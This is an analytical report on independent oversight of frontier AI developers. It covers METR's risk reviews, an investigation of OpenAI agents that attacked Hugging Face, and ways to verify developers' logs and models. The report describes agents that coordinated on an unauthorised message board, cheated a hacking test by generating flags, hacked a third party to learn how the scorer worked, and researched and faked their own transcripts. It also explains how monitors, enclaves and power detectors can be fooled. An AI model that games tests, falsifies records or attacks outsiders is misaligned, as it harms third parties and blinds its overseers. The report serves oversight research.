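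Anthropic was revising its report in response to METR's review, so METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice because if an evaluator publishes only its last version, readers cannot tell a company that fixed a serious flaw under pressure from one that never had the flaw.

In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is notes. The report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay had become a long time. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, could have requested an external review but had not.

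METR reviewed two sections that autumn anyway. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it read both the public report and a private version for the section on automated research. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which it could not have discovered from that version alone.

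### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of one company's argument can't show whether the whole industry has a problem. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into industry-wide reports. The first report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to Wiblin.

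METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (which harmful actions they were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). METR relied on each company to share its most capable internal models. A company that withheld its strongest model would have looked safer than it was, and METR would have had trouble noticing.

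METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary that appears to be machine-generated, METR also analysed 44 misalignment incidents and found cheating in 16% of successes on hard tasks, but these figures need checking against the original. In other exercises in 2026, METR found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

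The warning soon looked reasonable. Seven weeks after publication, OpenAI's agents were organising themselves on a message board that nobody had authorised. They pursued large projects of their own for days, though this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI's staff had launched the agents.

Over roughly the same period, from February to April, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work (Backlist, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). A survey of that size can show how widely staff use the tools, but it is a poor way to measure how much faster their companies work as a result. METR examined that question at Anthropic later in the year.

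METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. Companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response.

But METR also let companies withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before they approved the release of their information. If five companies had joined and METR's private report on one of them was damning, that company could have left, and the public would have read a report on the other four without learning of the fifth. Readers of the actual report can't rule this out. Companies with less to hide are more likely to stay, so an industry-wide assessment that allows silent withdrawal will tend to be too favourable.

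METR admitted to other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting detail without any note in the text. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, and readers can't tell from the report which is the most dangerous. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful researcher might do the same, but METR said it did so partly to preserve its working relationships.

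### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

A risk report asks what might happen, whereas an incident investigation starts from something that did. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate AI misbehaviour, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. It reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack the next day. The investigation fell well short of the proposal:

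| Access that METR's proposal calls for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
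| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling the model was a sensible safety measure, but it also prevented outsiders from testing an explanation by running the model again.

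The team was Wijk and Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, so the team could not address the decision to restart on 7 July.

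**Getting a fair sample of the records.** On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. This kind of sample overrepresents agents that joined the attack and can miss those that only talked about it or refused. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had accessed the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

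METR then checked how much was missing from its transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If 91 of the messages had been traceable, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 96%. The check is still much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant.

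The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those times and checked its method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. The interviews helped mainly with this sort of work. Staff explained how they had assembled the data, which the team could otherwise easily have misread.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

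Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. METR saw no sign of deception in Sol's analysis but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its transcripts.

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to generate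 the flags without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. OpenAI had set up no such check. METR concluded that agents then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked outputs, though as far as the team could see, these were all obvious small-scale tests.

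The agents' reasoning shows why they wanted to get past the scorer, but not why so many were willing to hack a third party after recognising that this was outside their task. One researcher at OpenAI suggested that training agents to collaborate might have led them to treat messages from other agents as instructions, but the team had no mandate to look into training.

METR had agreed that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures such as the size of the agents' budgets, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. For readers wondering whether other OpenAI models might behave the same way, the training information is probably the worst loss. METR marked these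 cuts in the text.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside team's 91-page report. The team's report does not verify OpenAI's account, because the team had not seen it before publication and checking its claims was out of scope.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. METR praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in while the company's own investigation was still going on. Both views are fair. The team learned far more than outsiders usually do, but OpenAI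 decided which days the team could investigate, a decision that airlines don't get to make in crash investigations.

### How fast Anthropic's development is accelerating

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied the pace of development across Anthropic rather than a single model or incident. If AI greatly speeds up the creation of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than safety work can prepare for them. METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

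Anthropic gave METR measurements from each stage of training, computing power figures, test results for unreleased models, internal analyses and forecasts, and interviews with researchers, according to the German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

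METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

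Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher figures, saying in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. For example, if half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8).

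There were also reasons to doubt the main estimate. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

In August, Anthropic had said that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR instead compared October's progress with the company's own past, so its result does not directly contradict Anthropic's statement. Still, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

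Outsiders can't easily settle that, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. It added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so a reader who saw everything might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

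Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off. The company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

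The roadmap argument is a good one. If a way of using AI doubles the pace of research, describing it publicly would probably help every competitor. The commercial reason deserves less sympathy when it comes from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Neither reason justifies withholding the full report from a second evaluator or a government institute that had promised to keep it secret.

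### What a reader can check

The four kinds of review leave readers with very different amounts to check for themselves.

| Review | Readers can check | Rests on METR's word | Rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the published arguments make sense, and whether METR's objections to them do | That the redactions were justified; what the private versions contain | Most checklist answers; the estimate of computing power |
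| Frontier Risk Report | Evidence from public models, system cards and other published work | Results on internal models; that the unmarked redactions did not matter | How each company used and monitored AI; which model was its best |
| Hugging Face investigation | That many ExploitGym tasks are impossible; the published excerpts | The number of agents involved, their motives, and how complete the transcripts were | That the transcripts were unredacted; that the team missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July |
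| Anthropic's acceleration | Progress of released models | That progress has roughly doubled, and that AI is the main cause | The underlying data, including scores of unreleased models |

The reviews of risk reports are the easiest for readers to evaluate, because Anthropic published its argument and METR published its objections. A careful reader doesn't need confidential documents to judge whether a model might hide a goal without writing it down.

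Outsiders can verify the least in the November report, although its conclusion matters most. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The unreleased models make the case for a steady acceleration much stronger, but outsiders cannot reproduce their scores. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can test them and check METR's estimate, but by then the company will have newer ones.

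METR's findings deserve considerable trust because it has published conclusions that its hosts can't have welcomed and describes its own compromises in unusual detail. But almost everything that independent reviews have revealed about the inside of these companies comes from METR, and Wijk and Cotra worked on both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. If the two share a mistaken assumption, nobody else has seen enough to correct it.

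Records held by a third party would help with this. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack, and METR found that it matched the transcripts on the date the agents lost access, 13 July. That is a small point, but Hugging Face had its own evidence for it, which OpenAI could not have redacted.

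## Checking that the evidence is genuine and complete

Overseers seldom have a second set of records, like Hugging Face's, to compare with the developer's. Usually the developer supplies the model, the logs and the explanation of both. Before relying on this evidence, an overseer needs to know whether the tested model is the one in use, whether anyone has altered the records, and whether the developer has left anything out.

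Confirming that an evaluator is testing the right model does little to show that the developer's logs are unedited or complete. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to trust OpenAI about which model was answering. Even a developer that provided the right model could edit the logs, or hand over unedited logs from most of its agents and withhold the rest.

Omissions are the hardest to detect because a missing record leaves nothing to examine. An overseer can detect changes to a file by comparing it with an earlier fingerprint of the same file. But to find a gap, the overseer has to know how many records there should be, and that count usually comes from the developer.

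### Fingerprints of weights and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a model from its hash.

A developer can commit to a model without revealing it by giving the evaluator a hash of its weights before testing begins. Later, someone hashes the weights on the production servers and compares the two hashes. A match proves that the files are identical, but a dishonest developer could hash the tested file and serve customers a different one. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because developers often quantise a model before serving it. Quantising stores the weights less precisely to save money, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost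 the same.

For a log, the developer can chain the hashes, calculating each from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = Hash(entryₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁)

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Editing entry 500 changes hash 500 and every hash after it. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies the same method to successive versions of a model's weights.

A developer with the only copy could still edit entry 500 and recalculate the rest of the chain, so the chain is useful only if an outsider already holds a later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if the operator runs a log that allows additions but not changes, everyone still has to trust the operator. A developer could fix this with little effort by emailing an evaluator one hash every evening. The evaluator could then detect any later change to that day's log.

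Website security already uses public logs of this kind, under a standard called Certificate Transparency, which *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites as a precedent. These logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash, the "root", is left. Once a developer has published the root, it can prove that a particular transcript is in a log of a million by showing about 20 other hashes, without revealing any other transcript. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests that developers keep two such trees, one for records of model outputs and one for checkpoints.

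Hashing a log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Hashing the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, would have preserved the outputs that the agents had faked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also points out that an attacker could keep some outputs out of the log, or log an innocent answer while sending a different one. Neither method changes an existing entry, so the hashes would still match.

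Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a hash chain to record training. Their software fingerprints the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the data at each update, then repeats a random selection of updates to check that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs. If it repeats 1% of updates, a developer that faked 300 would escape this check about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but one that faked a single update would escape 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, they report that training took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

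Such a record could show whether test questions had entered the training data, so METR would not have to take the company's word that Anthropic hadn't trained on METR's public tasks. But the software looks for exact matches, so it would probably miss reworded questions. The fast version also depends on a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or take apart.

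### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip contains a secret signing key. When software loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. Outsiders check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of software they have inspected. The signed statement is a hardware attestation. (In a company attestation, by contrast, the developer simply gives its word.)

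Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for an auditor that won't reveal its test questions and a developer that won't reveal its weights:

1. An enclave starts from published software, creates encryption keys and attests to both.
2. The auditor and the developer check the attestation, then send their material in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
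3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When customers later use the model in another enclave, that enclave hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each answer comes with its own attestation.

The fourth step links the audited model to the one in use, which a hash supplied by the developer cannot do.

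The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model quantised to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on CPUs because of the limits of Amazon's enclaves, and generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline cost figure of 21.7 times compares CPUs outside an enclave with the GPU. The quantised model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full-precision model, so auditing one is not quite the same as auditing the other.

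GPUs that support enclaves greatly reduce this overhead. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran another 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100. The protection reduced throughput by 15% with a single request and 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and increased the time to the first token by 9% to 16%. But the largest models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not yet support several GPUs at once.

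The overseer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cohere, which develops language models, states in the *Security Model* for its attested product that some firmware is also closed to inspection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its technology does not protect against vulnerable code inside the enclave, a compromised administrator of the attestation service, or physical attack.

Physical attack is the most serious of these weaknesses for oversight. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that connects to a server's memory and observes the encrypted traffic. They used it to extract a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security status, which let them sign false attestations. They also ran unprotected GPU workloads that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025)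 notes that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. This requirement makes theft harder, but it doesn't hinder a developer, which already controls the kernels of its own machines.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but a developer under oversight may own the data centre where its servers run. An attestation from that data centre is therefore weak evidence if the developer is determined to cheat. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now verify where a machine is, or accept only particular chips they know are in secure places. An overseer could similarly insist on a machine held by someone other than the developer.

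### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to prove how well a hidden model scores on an auditor's test:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and the acceptable range of scores.
2. The developer fixes the model's architecture and commits to its weights.
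3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text.
4. The developer runs the model, and sends its score with commitments to the intermediate values in the calculation.
5. The auditor checks these values at random points.

Since the commitment comes before the test text, the developer can't tune the model to the test. The random checks work because the developer must encode the values as polynomials, and two different polynomials of limited degree agree at very few points. A false calculation would pass only if it matched the true one at points the developer could not predict, which is extremely unlikely. The auditor can therefore check an enormous calculation with very little work.

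Liang and colleagues report that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At 13 billion parameters it takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can verify the result in under half a second. But they calculated these figures by adding up timings for separate operations on synthetic inputs, so nobody has yet shown that the full system works end to end at this speed. Each figure also covers only 512 tokens of text. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 passages of that length would take about 36 hours, and many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long.

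The proof shows what the committed weights scored, but the developer could still serve a different model. To rule that out, the developer would also have to prove that individual answers to customers came from the committed weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this with a separate proof for each layer, totalling about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. An auditor can save time by checking only some of the layers, but needs to check all of them for the full guarantee. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims its framework can support a model with 671 billion parameters, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, zero-knowledge proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

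Proving that a developer trained a model as it claims is even harder. Liang and colleagues note that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Customers who pay for one model may get a cheaper one. They can test for this without the company's help by comparing the answers they get with those from a trusted copy. An overseer could use the same methods to check whether the public is getting the model that evaluators tested.

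Cai and colleagues tried several methods and found that they struggled with subtle changes:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised models from the originals. Their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
- Asking a model what it is revealed at most its family and maker. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually fooled this test.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantised version 77.8%.
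- A statistical comparison of whole batches of answers worked for some larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, it raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest company.

A company can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Overseers would do better to buy access as ordinary customers and write new questions.

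The probabilities a model assigns to each token are a much stronger signal, although they vary a little with hardware and software. Many companies don't disclose these probabilities, and the auditor needs a copy of the real model for comparison. Outsiders can't get a copy of a closed model, but an embedded evaluator with white-box access might.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect partial substitution from text alone. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest differences in settings shift the whole batch together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stay surprising under any setting. The study tested this on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest commercial endpoints. The testers could run the weights of both claimed models themselves. For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM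 Identity Substitution* (2026) relies only on the summaries of reasoning that companies show users, because outsiders typically can't see internal logs or control how the model generates its answers.

### Finding what was left out

Suppose a cluster has run 100,000 jobs and 1% of them are missing from the company's log. An auditor gets an independent list of all the jobs, draws 300 at random and looks each one up in the log. The chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing job. If the auditor instead draws the sample from the company's own log, that chance is zero, even if the sample includes all 99,000 logged jobs, because every job in it is in the log by definition.

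| Share of jobs missing from the log | Chance that 300 jobs from an independent list reveal a gap | Jobs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost certain | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The method is good at finding sloppy record-keeping and large-scale concealment, but poor at finding a few jobs that someone especially wanted to hide. A gap in the log does not prove concealment, since a job may have crashed before it was recorded.

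An independent list of the jobs a developer has run is hard to get. A cloud company's billing records might provide one if the developer rents its computers, but a developer that owns its data centres also runs the software that schedules the jobs. If someone deleted a job from both the log and the scheduler's list, an auditor comparing the two would find no gap.

METR used a version of this method when it checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board. The board was a second record of the same events, and the agents had no reason to make it agree with OpenAI's files. But METR could not independently confirm that its copy of the board was complete.

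For large training runs, an overseer can count computing power instead of jobs, a method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls compute accounting. The overseer estimates how much computing the chips did in total, subtracts what the declared jobs needed, and asks what the rest was for. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, the total is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 7 million, 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too little for a training run that needs a million chip-hours, but enough for one that needs 200,000 or fewer.

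A dishonest developer could hide a job by exaggerating how much computing power its declared jobs needed. The verifier can guard against this by assuming that the declared jobs ran efficiently, although an honest developer's waste will then look like a hidden job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests re-running parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that they took place. All of this requires careful measurement, and one recommendation OpenAI listed from the 2020 report on verifiable claims was that at least one lab should estimate a single project's computing power in great detail and publish the lessons.

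Physical sensors could provide measurements that the developer's software cannot falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one GPU running a small model with 168 million parameters. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, then set a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

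The detector was easy to sabotage during set-up. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss training that ran alongside ordinary requests. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it worked.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training with a single power meter for a whole facility. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication between chips about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of such observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least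 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

These results are encouraging for detecting training by a company that has promised not to do any. But frontier developers train models all the time, and neither study tested whether a sensor could distinguish an undeclared large training run from a declared one. Sensors also can't find a deleted transcript. An agent session in which a model sabotages its monitor may use so little computing that meter readings wouldn't reveal the missing record.

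### What frontier developers already use

| Technique | Furthest tested | Known use in oversight of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Public logs of website certificates; training records for a 2-billion-parameter model | None |
| Attested audits | An 8-billion-parameter model | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score | Separate operations at the size of a 13-billion-parameter model | None |
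| Tests for a substituted model | Commercial services offering open models | None |
| Power sensors | One GPU; simulated data centres | None |
| Sampling against a second record | About 1,300 agent transcripts | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 |

"None" means no evaluator or developer is publicly known to have used the technique for this purpose. Developers may well use hashes internally, as most software companies do.

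Hardware attestation is probably the closest to wider use. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic announced joint research with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on tools to protect its model weights and its users' data. The resulting paper covers attestation of the software that handles a request. According to Irregular, this lets the parties confirm that the software does not copy or leak confidential data. Cohere already sells something similar. But these systems mainly reassure customers about their data and developers about their weights. An overseer would also need the attestation to identify the model and link it to an audit.

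The table helps explain why Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest AI Assurance Levels out of reach. The only technique already in use depended on luck, because the agents had built a message board nobody had planned.

### Cost, leaks and false confidence

An overseer can verify a developer's logs by checking a random sample. Developers can reasonably object to checking everything, because adding 19% to the time of a frontier training run would be very expensive and proving every answer to every customer would be impractical. The developer can instead commit to all its logs, which takes very little computation, and the overseer can then choose a few entries at random for more demanding checks. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which entries the overseer will choose, it has to keep all of them accurate. Proofs also need some preparation once for each model. Liang and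 colleagues report that committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds of GPU time per billion parameters, which would come to about a day and a half for a trillion-parameter model if the trend held.

More checking could also mean more leaks. A power trace shows the rhythm of training, which Kimpson and colleagues say depends on the model's size and how the developer divides the work among chips, and a rival would like to know both. Enclaves reduce the number of people who see secrets, but an attacker who broke into one could get both the weights and the test questions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but admit that this makes a leak more likely, since an attacker would need to break only one manufacturer's hardware.

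Even so, an evaluator who receives a hash or a zero-knowledge proof learns far less confidential information than one who reads the files. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The overseer would then need to trust that system, though attestation could at least confirm which version had run.

The more serious objection is that certificates can create false confidence. A certificate with a valid signature looks conclusive, and few readers will ask what it certifies. Liang and colleagues warn that their proofs do not establish anything broader about a model's safety. A model that recognised a test and behaved well would get a genuine certificate for a misleading score. Similarly, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* points out that logging alone does not satisfy the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, which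 is separate from its record-keeping duty.

Publishing the exact claim next to each certificate would help, for example "these weights got this score on these questions". Overseers should also test their own checks with realistic attempts to cheat. In Kimpson's sabotaged set-up, an inspector who tested with disguised training would have found the fault that a test with undisguised training missed. For logs, an overseer could arrange for a few of the developer's staff to run some jobs and delete the records, then see whether the auditors notice.

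## Who pays and who chooses the evaluators

Even with genuine and complete evidence, an evaluator may be lenient with a company it depends on. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty to red-team its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales.

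Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. They also agreed to invest jointly in a centre for designing new products. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore has little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it has a strong interest in customers trusting both companies.

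Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly, citing its urgency, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, far more than any nonprofit evaluator is known to have, though the expectation is not binding.

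The researchers who signed September's public letter wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Faculty doesn't meet the first condition. Anthropic's own criteria are looser. They rule out shares in the company and financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly claim to meet them.

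### Dependence without a fee

METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free use to AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage co-founded. These gifts can be large. OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, were worth about $400,000.

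METR could probably now afford to pay for the public models it uses. But only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model, so even an evaluator funded by donations needs the developer's goodwill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests as informal pilots, for which companies gave non-public access and computing credits, and calls for formal commitments on access instead. According to Formosa Deportiva, which cited CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

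Evaluators also recruit from the companies they check. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with the developers for staff. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI later has a reason not to embarrass it. Someone arriving from a developer may still own its shares, which employees usually can't sell for some time (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*), and so could lose money by writing a damaging report about it.

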